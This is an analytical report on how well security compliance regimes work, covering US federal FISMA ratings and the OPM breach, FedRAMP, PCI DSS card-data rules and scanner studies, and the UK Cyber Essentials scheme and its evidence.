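The 2014 act told inspectors general to judge whether a programme was effective as well as whether it complied. Before that, they mostly answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether staff had received security training, according to the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report* (2024) by CIGIE, the inspectors general's council. Inspectors general now rate each area from level 1, where a process is improvised, to level 5, where the agency continually improves it. Level 4, where the agency measures how well the process works, normally counts as effective.

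GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) reports that, by that standard, inspectors general found the programmes of 15 of the 23 large civilian agencies ineffective for fiscal year 2022. CIGIE reports a better result, with about 60 percent of agencies effective in each year from 2020 to 2023, but its figure includes some 60 small and independent agencies, which get better ratings. CIGIE's best guess is that small agencies do better because they have fewer offices to coordinate.

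The ratings also depend on how they are calculated. Until 2023 an area was rated at the most common level among its answers. CIGIE gives the example of an area with three answers at level 2 and four at level 4, which was rated level 4. The newer method averages those answers, giving (3 × 2 + 4 × 4) / 7, or about 3.1. The agency's security is the same, but only the older method rates it as effective. Inspectors general can also override the calculated result if they give a risk-based reason. In 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cut the questions to 20 core ones, and effectiveness ratings rose 12 percent at large agencies and fell 9 percent at small ones. CIGIE attributes the shift to the change of questions.

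Newer results vary widely. The inspector general's office at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA OIG) rated the agency at level 4 for fiscal year 2025. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration fell short in nine of ten areas. Auditors again found long-standing weaknesses at the Department of Veterans Affairs. MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees* reports the department's reply that the auditors had not fully captured the current state of its programme. *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the IRS improved in some areas in 2026 but was still rated "not effective".

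Auditors sampled seven IRS systems and found that six had critical vulnerabilities that staff had not fixed within the required 30 days, according to *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report* (O'Bannon, 2026). The sample is small, but this finding is more informative than the overall rating because an attacker can exploit an unpatched flaw directly, unlike a missing signature on a plan.

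### Better scores and more incidents

OMB separately scores agencies on whether they have adopted specific tools and practices. These include software that monitors computers for signs of attack and the removal of old rules requiring special characters in passwords, so the list can drop a control that has gone out of favour. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report* (2024) shows 12 agencies above 90 points out of 100 in fiscal year 2023, up from one the year before.

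Reported incidents rose in the same year. ExecutiveGov's *Latest FISMA Report Shows Increase in Cyber Incident Reports in FY 2023* gives a total of 32,211, up 9.9 percent, which implies about 29,300 the year before. GAO's figure for that earlier year was 30,659, which would make the increase only 5 percent. Major incidents rose from three, according to GAO, to eleven, according to Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024).

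These numbers don't show that the new tools failed, because an agency that installs better detection will find intrusions it would previously have missed, and 96 percent of civilian agencies improved their detection scores that year. Attackers may also have tried harder. The earlier fall from 35,277 incidents in 2017 to 30,659 in 2022 can't be credited to FISMA either, because the count mixes trivial breaches of policy with serious attacks. The largest category in 2022 was "other/unknown", where agencies could not identify the route of attack, which is the information a threat model most needs.

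The people who run these programmes think the law has helped. GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance* (2022) found that officials at 14 of the 24 large agencies said FISMA had improved their programme's effectiveness to a great extent, and officials at the other ten said to a moderate extent. They were judging their own work, and a law that requires an agency to have a security programme also gives its security chief a budget. But they also have to do the paperwork, so they might have been expected to complain. Kellet did complain that he spent nearly four weeks a year on reports he doubted were of any use to OMB, but he still thought that monthly scans with repair deadlines had made systems more secure.

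His distinction seems right. The evidence that the regime has worked is strongest for specific duties that somebody can test on a machine. It is weaker for the general cycle of assessment and authorisation, and nobody has compared breach rates at otherwise similar agencies with better and worse ratings.

### The OPM breach

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's staff records and, in 2015, also held its security clearance files. That year it disclosed that intruders had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people, including applicants' answers about their finances, relatives and drug use. In a separate but related theft, they took the personnel records of 4.2 million people. American officials attributed the attack to China.

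OPM's inspector general had given plenty of warning. The audit for fiscal year 2014 found 11 major systems operating without a valid authorisation and no complete inventory of servers and databases. None of the 47 major applications required staff to log in with their government smart card, which mattered a great deal because an intruder got in with a contractor's login details in May 2014. Republican staff on the House oversight committee investigated the breach in 2016 and concluded that basic required controls and quicker use of detection tools could have prevented or at least limited the theft.

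| Weakness at OPM | Did the regime already require something? | Likely effect on the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Login with a password alone | Yes, a second proof of identity | Large: the intruder used stolen login details |
| No complete inventory | Yes, in every baseline | Moderate: unknown machines are hard to watch |
| Lapsed authorisations | Yes | Unclear: a signature stops nobody, but the tests behind it might have led to repairs |
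| Unencrypted records | Yes, protection of stored data at moderate impact and above | Small: a Homeland Security official testified that the intruder's valid login would have defeated encryption |
| A foreign intelligence service wanted the whole collection | Only through risk assessment and tailoring | Large: it bore on what to protect first |

Most of the table is evidence that OPM was at fault and the checklist was sound. The intruder would have had a much harder time if the agency had followed the checklist's login requirements. The need for smart cards had been well known for years, so a threat model would not have revealed it.

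The last row is different because an impact rating can record how severe a leak of clearance files would be, but not who wants the files or how that attacker works. OPM had some of this information. In March 2014 Homeland Security told it about an earlier intruder, who had been taking documents about its systems. OPM watched that intruder and expelled him in May, but by then a second intruder was already inside. With hundreds of overdue tasks, OPM needed to know where to start, and a current threat model would have pointed to the clearance database and the contractors' accounts.

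Other agencies had similar problems. Three years after the breach, a White House report found that many agencies did not know how hackers were targeting them and could not tell when large amounts of data were leaving their networks, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The White House report rated about three-quarters of agencies' cybersecurity programmes "at risk" or "at high risk".

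The SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, is a harder case for the catalogue. Russia's foreign intelligence service inserted malicious code into updates of network-monitoring software, and agencies installed the updates, as the catalogue requires. NIST had added a family of supply-chain controls three months before the discovery, but agencies had not had time to act on them. Inspectors general began to ask about these controls in 2021, and the answers did not affect agencies' ratings until 2022. In 2023, the question on outside suppliers' security still had the lowest score of the 20 core questions, according to CIGIE's figures.

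### Scoring the catalogue against observed attacks

If an agency can't implement 287 controls at once, it would help to know which ones stop the most attacks. Several federal projects have tried to work this out using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains the catalogue.

CISA's .govCAR, which grew out of a similar review at the Defense Department, starts with the attacker's actions, such as sending a malicious e-mail or logging in with a stolen password. Analysts weight the actions by how often attackers use them. They then judge whether each defence can protect against an action, detect it or help staff respond to it, and map the gaps. Suppose that stolen passwords feature in 60 of 100 intrusions and infected USB sticks in two. A control that blocks half of the password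 attacks affects 30 intrusions, while a perfect control on USB sticks affects two. An impact baseline might list both controls without ranking them.

FedRAMP, the programme that assesses cloud services once so that many agencies can use the result, applied this approach to SP 800-53. With CISA's help, it scored each control in NIST's high baseline on how well it protects against, detects or helps respond to the techniques in ATT&CK. It used the scores to decide which controls to require of cloud companies in addition to NIST's. Its 2023 high list has 410 controls, which is 40 more than NIST's baseline and slightly fewer than the 421 in FedRAMP's previous list. NIST had revised its baseline between the two lists, so the reduction isn't due to the scoring alone.

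MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense published a simpler tool in 2020. Its analysts matched the mitigations that ATT&CK suggests for each technique to controls in SP 800-53, recording more than 6,300 links. An agency that is concerned about a particular group of attackers can look up the group's known techniques and find the controls linked to them. The links provide the traceability that NIST's baselines lack, but they show only that a control may help and don't estimate by how much.

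All these methods are limited to attacks that somebody has observed and reported, and they give little or no weight to controls against hazards without an attacker, such as a backup site in case of flood. The scores also rely on experts' judgement of controls that work as intended, whereas OPM's trouble was that its controls were absent. Researchers could test the scores by checking whether agencies with more of the high-scoring controls suffer fewer successful attacks, but the incident data is probably too poor.

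### FedRAMP 20x

A cloud company that wanted FedRAMP approval traditionally had to find an agency to sponsor it, describe in writing how it met each of several hundred controls, and pay an outside assessor to check. The process could take a year or more, and the description began to go out of date as soon as the company changed its software.

The GSA, which runs FedRAMP, announced a replacement called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025 and began with a pilot for low-impact services. Companies in the pilot needed no sponsor. They show that they meet a shorter set of "key security indicators", such as using phishing-resistant login methods for all users, instead of writing a long explanation for each control. The GSA expects them to prove as much of this as possible with automated checks that can run every day.

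FedRAMP 20x moves from named controls towards control objectives. This gives companies more freedom to choose their methods, and it addresses Brody's complaint, because faking a daily check of login settings is much harder than recycling a document. But FedRAMP still chooses the indicators, and companies don't have to derive them from threats to their own services. Automation also favours requirements that a machine can check. Software can confirm that every account uses a smart card, but it won't detect that a contractor's account shouldn't be able to read 21 million clearance files.

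## PCI DSS: card-data rules with an option to justify alternatives

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, keeps named controls as the default, but since 2022 it has let companies substitute their own controls if they can show that the substitutes work as well. FedRAMP 20x instead replaces named controls with broader indicators for every company that joins.

### Who writes the standard and who checks it

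The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) began in 2004 as a programme led by Visa. In 2006 Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which now maintains the standard. Companies follow it mainly because their contracts require it, with card brands imposing it on banks and banks imposing it on their merchants. The standard covers any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, and any whose systems could affect the security of that data, such as a firm whose web server generates a payment page.

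The current version, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), has 12 principal requirements, which cover subjects from firewalls to staff policies. These break down into many controls. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) counted 851 in version 3.2. Many are very specific. For instance, a company must lock an account after at most ten failed logins and make users log in again after 15 idle minutes. The council prints the purpose of the requirements beside them, often including the threat, so a company can see why it needs a control. NIST's federal baselines don't link controls to threats in this way. But the council has done this threat modelling only once, for everyone who handles cards.

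The company's own analysis now has a narrower role. BDO's *PCI DSS V4.0 Targeted Risk Analysis* explains that version 3.2.1 required a yearly assessment of critical assets, threats and vulnerabilities. Version 4 dropped that requirement, though the council still recommends the assessment. It instead requires a "targeted" analysis wherever the company may decide how often to do something, such as inspecting card terminals. A targeted analysis is probably more useful for setting an inspection schedule, but a company that does nothing else isn't prompted to ask which threats the list leaves out.

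How closely a merchant is checked depends mostly on its size. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes the usual levels. A merchant with more than six million card transactions a year needs an on-site audit by a Qualified Security Assessor, who examines documents and settings, watches people and systems at work, and interviews staff. Merchants with one to six million may also need an audit. All others must fill in a questionnaire and pass a quarterly scan of their systems, which an outside company runs over the internet. The most comprehensive merchant questionnaire has 340 questions, and a scanner could verify the answers to only 31.

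One assessor told Stevens and colleagues that fines for non-compliance are common and run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the company fixes the problem. If non-compliance leads to a breach, the company can also lose the right to take card payments.

### Breaches at certified companies

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for US merchants, disclosed in January 2009 that intruders had captured card data on its network. Prosecutors put the total stolen from Heartland and several other companies at more than 130 million card numbers. Heartland had passed a PCI DSS assessment in 2008. The retailer Target passed one in September 2013, but intruders breached it that November and stole data on 40 million cards.

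The industry replies that these companies were no longer compliant when the intruders got in. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant providers after the breach, and Ellen Richey, then in charge of risk at Visa, said in 2009 that no investigation had yet found that a company was compliant when it was breached.

A certificate reflects a company's compliance on the days when the assessor visits. Stevens and colleagues report that many organisations do their compliance work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. The assessor they spoke to said that companies typically assign one or two people to work full-time on repairs for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

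But the reply would probably be true even if the standard did nothing to prevent breaches. If a company has 851 controls and each is in place 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all are in place on a given day is 0.999^851, or about 43 percent. An investigator who checked every control would find a lapse at about 57 percent of such companies picked at random. After a breach, the investigator also knows where to look, and the card brands that receive the findings have a financial interest in them because non-compliance can justify a fine.

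In a fair test, the same investigators would examine similar companies that had not been breached. If they found serious lapses at 95 percent of breached companies and 57 percent of the others, that would be decent evidence that compliance protects card data. But if "compliant" means that no control has lapsed, and investigators look for lapses only after a breach, then no breach can count as evidence against the standard. A lack of breaches at certified companies doesn't support the standard either, because nobody knows how many of those companies have also had lapses.

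### How well the scanners check

To test how merchants' compliance is checked, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with OpenCart, a software package that real merchants use, and planted 35 security flaws in it. An outside scanner could in principle find 29 of these, and the council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The team bought or tried out six scanning services, four of them approved by the council. After each service's first scan, they fixed only what it told them to fix and ordered another scan, until the shop got its certificate.

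| Scanning service | Approved by the council? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because they use the same technology, although one cost $2,995 a year and the other $495. Even the best service certified a shop with seven flaws that the rules required the merchant to fix. None of the six found the login forms that let an attacker send commands to the database, and none flagged the shop for sending passwords unencrypted.

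Some of the failures were errors of judgement. All six services noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which should have failed the shop automatically, but only two required a fix. The researchers point out that a lenient scanner may attract more customers than a strict one. Common Criteria laboratories, which vendors chose and paid, had a similar incentive to be lenient.

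The team also checked 1,203 live shops for existing flaws, using only 17 tests that would not disturb a working site. They found at least one must-fix flaw at 86 percent of the shops. That figure needs care because the most common must-fix flaw, found at 63 percent, was a missing check on scripts loaded from other sites, which an attacker could exploit only by tampering with one of those scripts. More directly dangerous flaws were rarer, with about 14 percent of shops allowing sensitive information to travel unencrypted and 9 percent running a vulnerable version of a remote-access program. The researchers assumed, reasonably but without proof, that most of these shops had passed a scan.

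The council told the researchers that it regularly warns scanning companies or removes them from its list, and that it keeps changing its test sites so that scanning companies can't learn the answers. The study is from 2019 and did not cover on-site audits, which may be much better but which most merchants never have.

### Problems that remain under perfect compliance

Better scanning would not fix faults in the standard itself. Stevens and colleagues looked for such faults by assuming that an organisation did exactly what the text required. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience, divided up three US standards and read them line by line. They then asked four compliance experts about 49 of the problems they found. The experts confirmed 36, called ten plausible and rejected three.

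| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Problems per 100 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 (tax data) | 309 | 81 | 26 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 (card data) | 851 | 46 | 5 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 (electric grid) | 79 | 21 | 27 |

PCI DSS does well on this count, though the last column depends on how finely each standard divides its controls. The researchers thought the grid standard was the strongest. They rated eight of the PCI DSS problems as high risk. One was that the standard required penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, but set no deadline for fixing what they found. Another was that it relied on antivirus software alone to keep out malicious programs. A smaller problem was that assessors had to examine certain monitoring tools only if the company had them. This rule could backfire, because a company worried about failing could remove the tools.

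The standard also applied its safeguards only to the part of a network that held card data. A company could pass with badly protected machines elsewhere on the network, which an intruder might use to reach that data. Stevens and colleagues reported their findings to the council through one of its member organisations, and were told that the draft of version 4 already included a change on this point.

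These are expert opinions about risk, with no breach data to support them. Only one expert, from that member organisation, judged the PCI DSS problems, and he confirmed 18 of the 20 he saw. All four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, which weakens the objection that nobody should read the standard so literally.

Rahaman and colleagues' study seems the more worrying of the two for card data. Many of the flaws they planted broke rules already in the standard, so a better list of rules would have made no difference to those flaws.

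### Forced password changes

A control can also stay on a list after the case for it has weakened. Requirement 8.3.9 of PCI DSS says that users who log in with only a password must change it at least every 90 days, unless the company uses an alternative described below. The rule is meant to limit how long a thief can use a password stolen without anyone knowing. If the theft happens at a random time in the 90 days, the thief has an average of 45 days before the password expires. The council adds that a shorter life leaves less time to crack a password.

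This reasoning assumes that knowing the old password doesn't help someone guess the new one. Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter of the University of North Carolina tested this assumption in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010). They used password records from more than 7,700 defunct university accounts whose owners had repeatedly been forced to change their passwords. Their program took an old password and tried common alterations, such as raising a number by one or replacing a letter with a symbol.

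An attacker with a stolen copy of the scrambled password file can test unlimited guesses. Under those conditions, the program worked out a later password from an old one within seconds in 41 percent of cases. Five guesses at the login page were enough for 17 percent of accounts. PCI DSS allows up to ten failed logins before it requires a lockout, so five guesses would not require one. The standard also bans reuse of the last four passwords, but a user who changes "Autumn-Leaf7" to "Autumn-Leaf8" complies.

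The data came from one university, and the researchers could study only passwords they had managed to crack, which were probably weaker than average. Expiry also stopped an attacker limited to five guesses in most cases. That benefit has to be weighed against the carelessness that frequent changes seem to cause. Stevens and colleagues call expiry rules obsolete, citing research that the rules encourage habits such as writing the new password down near the desk. They found such a rule in the IRS standard and concluded that it forced organisations into a worse decision than they might have made without a standard.

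In 2017, NIST's guideline SP 800-63B recommended that services not make people change passwords periodically, but required them to force a change when there was evidence that someone had stolen a password. The 2025 revision, SP 800-63B-4, prohibits services from requiring periodic changes, replacing "should not" with "shall not".

PCI DSS has only partly moved away from requiring password changes every 90 days. The rule does not apply where users need a second proof of identity, which the standard has required since 31 March 2025 for nearly all network access to the systems that hold card data. The rule therefore matters mainly for less sensitive systems connected to them. Even there, a company can instead use software that assesses each login in real time, from signs such as the user's location and device, and blocks suspicious ones. For accounts used by software rather than people, the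 company sets the interval between password changes through its own risk analysis.

A company that follows only NIST's advice would still fail the requirement. The council's stated objective is that nobody can keep using an "undetected compromised password" indefinitely, and changing passwords on evidence of theft deals only with detected thefts. A company may use different controls, but they must still address the same threat as the original rule.

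The checklist method is only partly to blame for this. Most security teams once believed in password expiry, so a company that wrote its own threat model in 2005 would very likely have included it. A shared list also has the advantage that the council can correct everyone's practice with one edit. But until it does, a company that has read the research must keep the control or go to some trouble to replace it.

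### The customised approach

PCI DSS has long made an exception for companies that cannot meet a requirement. If an old machine can't handle long passwords, for example, its owner can document the constraint and use "compensating controls" that deal with the added risk. Version 4 added the customised approach for companies that can meet the requirement but prefer another method. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Is the Customized Approach Right for Your Organization*, companies had asked for more freedom to use innovative techniques. The EU code of practice gives AI developers a comparable option.

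The company starts from the objective the council has written for the requirement and designs its own control, which must provide at least as much security as the listed one. A few requirements have no such objective, and the company must meet those as written.

The company must then do a targeted risk analysis, which the PCI Security Standards Council defines as one that focuses on a specific requirement. In it, the company must explain how it assessed the risk and why it believes the control meets the objective. Senior management must approve the documents, and the company must repeat the analysis at least once a year. The company cannot assume a weak attacker. VikingCloud's *PCI DSS 4.0 Targeted Risk Analysis* lists the premises behind the council's template, including that the attacker is "highly motivated and capable" and that more card data attracts more attacks. The Windows 2000 security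 target, by contrast, could assume a benign environment.

The company also records the control's details in a "controls matrix", tests the control and keeps evidence that it still works. GuidePoint Security's *PCI DSS 4.0* notes that the matrix can take any format as long as the information is complete. The test records must include the methods, dates and results.

Finally, the assessor reads all this and designs tests for the new control, because the council has written test procedures only for the listed ones. The assessor must decide whether the control meets the objective, and may not assess a control that he or she helped to design. But the assessor and the client are expected to agree beforehand that the control fully meets the objective, so the assessor's independence depends partly on being willing to tell a client that it doesn't.

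A hypothetical call centre shows what an entry might contain. Its staff often leave their desks, and the managers think 15 minutes is too long for a screen to stay unlocked.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Listed control (8.2.8) | The user must log in again after 15 idle minutes |
| Council's objective | Only the authorised user can use a session |
| Company's control | The computer locks five seconds after the user's radio badge moves out of range, or after 30 idle minutes |
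| Threat | A colleague or visitor copies card data at an unattended desk |
| Company's tests | Staff walk away from 50 desks, and logs confirm each lock |
| Assessor's tests | Leave a badge on the desk; relay its signal from another room; compare logs with door records |

The company might support its case by calculating how long screens are left open. Suppose that staff leave their desks 1,000 times a day, always for at least half an hour, and forget the badge ten times. The listed control leaves screens open for 1,000 × 15 = 15,000 minutes. The badge system leaves them open for 990 × 5 seconds plus 10 × 30 minutes, or about 383 minutes. But a capable attacker would wait for a forgotten badge, and would then have 30 minutes instead of the 15 allowed by the listed control. The assessor has to decide whether a control that is far better on average but worse in a few cases provides "at least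 as much" security. The company could avoid this question by cutting its backup timer to 15 minutes, but it would then meet the listed requirement and not need the customised approach.

### Who uses it

Companies that assess themselves by questionnaire cannot use the customised approach unless they bring in a qualified assessor. The card brands and banks can restrict its use further. The council intends it for organisations with strong risk management, such as those with a dedicated risk department, and warns that it takes more documentation and effort than the listed controls.

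*Preparing for the PCI DSS Customized Approach*, by the assessor firm Schellman, predicted that most organisations would stay with the listed controls. The incentives support this prediction. A company that chooses the customized approach has to pay for the design, the analysis and two sets of tests, and the assessor could still reject the result. Assessors also have reason to be reluctant, because they must devise the tests themselves instead of relying on the council's procedure, and must defend their judgement if a breach follows.

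There is still some confusion about what the customised approach is for. In June 2026, more than four years after version 4 appeared, the council issued further guidance on it and on compensating controls. The council's announcement, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, calls both options "often misunderstood", and Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS* (2026) reports that people often conflate them. In the council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*, its employee Lauren Holloway explains that a company can't use a compensating control to make up for a failing customised one, because it chose the customised control itself and is expected to make it work. The new guidance includes completed examples, which should make the paperwork easier for a large retailer, but a small shop that fills in the questionnaire still has to meet the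 listed requirements.

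## Cyber Essentials and the UK AI security code: a short list chosen from common attacks

Cyber Essentials, the British government's certification scheme, requires organisations to have five controls in place, whereas a merchant that assesses itself under PCI DSS may have to answer as many as 340 questions. The scheme has some of the best evidence for a fixed list of controls, though that evidence is weaker than the figures the government usually quotes suggest.

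### Five controls and the attacks behind them

Cyber Essentials began in June 2014. The purposes in this table come from the *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting. The attacks are illustrative examples.

| Control | Purpose | An attack it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Only necessary services are reachable from the internet | A criminal scans for computers that accept remote logins |
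| Secure configuration | Devices run only what they need, with safe settings | A criminal tries the manufacturer's default password |
| User access control | Only authorised people have accounts, with no more access than their job needs | A thief logs in as someone who left last year |
| Malware protection | Known malicious software cannot run | An employee opens an infected attachment |
| Security update management | Devices have the available fixes | A criminal exploits a flaw that the vendor has already fixed |

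The designers of Cyber Essentials had "commodity-level" attacks in mind. In the official definition, quoted in *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), the attacker works remotely, has no login, exploits a known vulnerability with tools that anyone can download or buy, and needs little specialist knowledge. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which runs the scheme with the science ministry, compares this to a thief trying a front door to see if it's unlocked.

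That description is the scheme's threat model. The government wrote it once, for organisations of every size, and reviews the controls every year. Applicants don't have to analyse their own threats. They see only the list of controls, without the rationale that a Common Criteria profile would include to link each control to particular attacks.

The scheme deliberately leaves out advanced, targeted attacks. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Requirements*, an early version of the rules, also excluded controls for detecting an attack or recovering from one. But nearly every small firm faces the threat that the scheme does address. Unlike the Windows 2000 evaluation, which assumed away the open internet, Cyber Essentials assumes that systems are exposed to it.

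For the basic certificate, an organisation completes an online self-assessment, a board member signs it, and a certification body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus has the same requirements, but an independent assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Certificates last a year, though the UK government's *Cyber Essentials Summary* describes each as only a "snapshot". An organisation without a certificate can't bid for certain central government contracts, such as those involving personal information. The original rules let organisations use alternative controls where a listed one was impractical.

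*Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis at the University of Strathclyde, concluded that buyers could not rely on either level of Cyber Essentials for independent assurance. It drew on a survey of large organisations, a reading of every question and test, and an interview with a former assessor. It also noted that attackers had compromised prominent organisations that were certified at the time. The criticism applies mainly to large organisations and to how compliance is checked, so the controls could still work well in a ten-person firm that implements them.

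### Testing the list against known vulnerabilities

In 2015 government-funded researchers at Lancaster University (Such et al.) assessed the five controls on paper. They drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the public lists for 2013 and 2014, replacing any that did not suit the study. They judged that the controls would fully mitigate 131, partly mitigate 61 and not mitigate the other eight.

They also studied four small firms, in finance, specialist scientific services, web development and hospitality, to see which vulnerabilities applied to real networks. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, the later journal version by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reports that 137 vulnerabilities applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 95 of these, partly mitigated 40 and did not mitigate the other two.

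This research is the source of the claim that Cyber Essentials stops 99 percent of internet vulnerabilities. Pye Tait Consulting applies that figure to all 200 vulnerabilities, but the Lancaster report gives it for those in the four firms and counts partial mitigation as success. The controls fully mitigated about two-thirds. The "partial" label may understate the protection, because in 38 of the 40 partial cases the firm was waiting for a vendor to release a fix and would be safe once it had installed it. Criminals who depend on ready-made tools often attack after that point.

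The test gave every vulnerability the same weight, so a flaw in an obscure program counted as much as one that criminals exploit daily. It also assumed almost perfect adherence to the rules, but practice can fall far short of that, as with the online shop that passed its PCI DSS scans despite serious flaws. The report's other main finding, that firms without the controls mitigated nothing, compares the scheme with doing nothing, but many firms already have some protection. In a 2023 government survey, a fifth of businesses reported having controls in all five areas, far more than held certificates.

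### Testing it against real breaches

In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from attacks that had succeeded. A security company gave them confidential reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of these, one researcher drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that led to the breach, and marked where a control could have interrupted those events. A second researcher checked the diagram.

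Badva and colleagues judged that the five controls alone would have stopped 17 of the 45 attacks in the first phase. Stopping the other 28 would also have required measures outside the list, such as staff training or log monitoring. In a narrower count, limited to the earliest events within that phase, the five controls alone were judged enough to stop 25.

Firewalls and secure configuration were relevant in 39 incidents, but security updates were relevant in only 19. Updates had contributed most in the Lancaster test, probably because it used a list of software vulnerabilities, most of which updates fix, while real intruders also send phishing emails and misuse legitimate administration tools.

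The 45 attacks all came from one company's files, and all of them got through, so the sample leaves out any that the controls had already blocked. The researchers also knew how each attack had unfolded, which makes the right control easier to identify. The result therefore doesn't show that Cyber Essentials stops 17 attacks in 45.

Nine of the incidents involved ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Backups would have helped those victims recover, but Cyber Essentials doesn't require them. Badva and colleagues question whether a list should cover only prevention, since this assumes that someone can identify every necessary control in advance. This is a good argument for adding backups to the list, because they limit the damage even when the attacker uses a route nobody foresaw.

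### What users report

Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former users of Cyber Essentials and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Among users, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them better against common threats. The evaluation did not try to measure successful attacks, because these may be rare and organisations may not disclose them. Uncertified organisations were similarly confident in their own security, so confidence is a poor guide to protection.

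Users also rated how far they would have adopted each control without the scheme, and the averages ran from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10, which would mean that certification changed little. Pye Tait Consulting suspects that users were somewhat overconfident, and one large business said it learned that 500 to 600 machines were near the end of their life only because of Cyber Essentials.

Under ISO 27001, an international standard, an organisation assesses its own risks and selects controls to suit them. The survey included 53 organisations with an ISO 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate, and 42 percent of them said they met only some of the scheme's five controls. Some may have had good substitutes, and the sample is small, but the result suggests that organisations can go through a formal risk process and still miss basic protections.

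### The insurance figure

The government's preferred evidence for the scheme is insurance data. The NCSC reported in its 2023 review that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80 percent fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. The figure later rose to 92 percent. In the anniversary speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark cited it to argue that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improved security.

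Insurance claims are better evidence than opinions, because a firm that has lost money has a reason to report it. But the firms with certificates chose to get them, or had customers who insisted. They may already have had better IT staff and more careful managers, and so would have made fewer claims anyway. This selection effect could be large, since The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that fewer than 1 percent of eligible organisations held a certificate.

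Selection alone can produce a large difference in claims between certified and uncertified firms. Suppose, as an invented example, that careful firms have a 1 percent chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 5 percent chance, and certification changes neither. If 90 percent of certified firms are careful, their average chance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 percent. If 30 percent of uncertified firms are careful, their average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8 percent. Certified firms would then make 63 percent fewer claims on average.

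It's harder to reach 92 percent this way. Certified firms in the example would have to claim at a rate of about 0.3 percent, so the controls would need to prevent 78 percent of the claims they would otherwise make. For selection to explain the whole gap, certified firms would have to be 12.5 times less likely to claim for reasons unrelated to the scheme. That seems like a large difference, so the controls probably prevent some claims.

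Other biases could push the figure either way. Some uncertified firms have all five controls, which would make the scheme look less effective than it is. Many certified firms get insurance with the certificate at no extra cost. If the comparison includes them, some may not have claimed because they forgot they were covered, which would make the scheme look more effective than it is. A percentage also doesn't show how many claims it is based on.

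Selection is less of a problem in the case of St James's Place, a wealth manager that requires Cyber Essentials Plus of all the firms in its partner network, including those that wouldn't have chosen it. According to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, the company reports about 80 percent fewer security incidents. However, IASME runs the scheme, and the partners may have made other improvements at the same time.

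The government could get a much better answer by offering certification by lottery. It has already paid for 311 small organisations in selected sectors to get Cyber Essentials Plus. If the 3.8 percent in the example were the true rate, 311 firms that lost the lottery would make about 12 claims a year. If certification cut claims by 92 percent, 311 winners would make about one. A trial of that size could detect an effect that large but would probably miss a small one.

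### Counting attack techniques

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, publishes a longer list called the CIS Controls. CIS divides the measures, which it calls safeguards, into three groups by cost and difficulty. It describes the first group, IG1, as "essential cyber hygiene" for every organisation.

CIS tests the list with its Community Defense Model. Like the federal projects that score controls against observed attacks, the model uses ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' techniques. CIS took the five most common types of attack from industry data, identified the techniques each involves, and checked which safeguards defend against them. In version 2.0 of the model (CIS, 2021), IG1 covers 77 percent of the techniques and the full list covers 91 percent. IG1 covers 78 percent of the techniques used in ransomware and 83 percent of those used in targeted intrusions.

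These results support starting with a short list, because the two harder and more expensive groups add only 14 percentage points. They don't mean that IG1 prevents 77 percent of breaches. CIS counts a technique as covered if a safeguard can either mitigate or detect it, and detection doesn't stop an attack unless someone responds. Techniques also differ in how often attackers use them.

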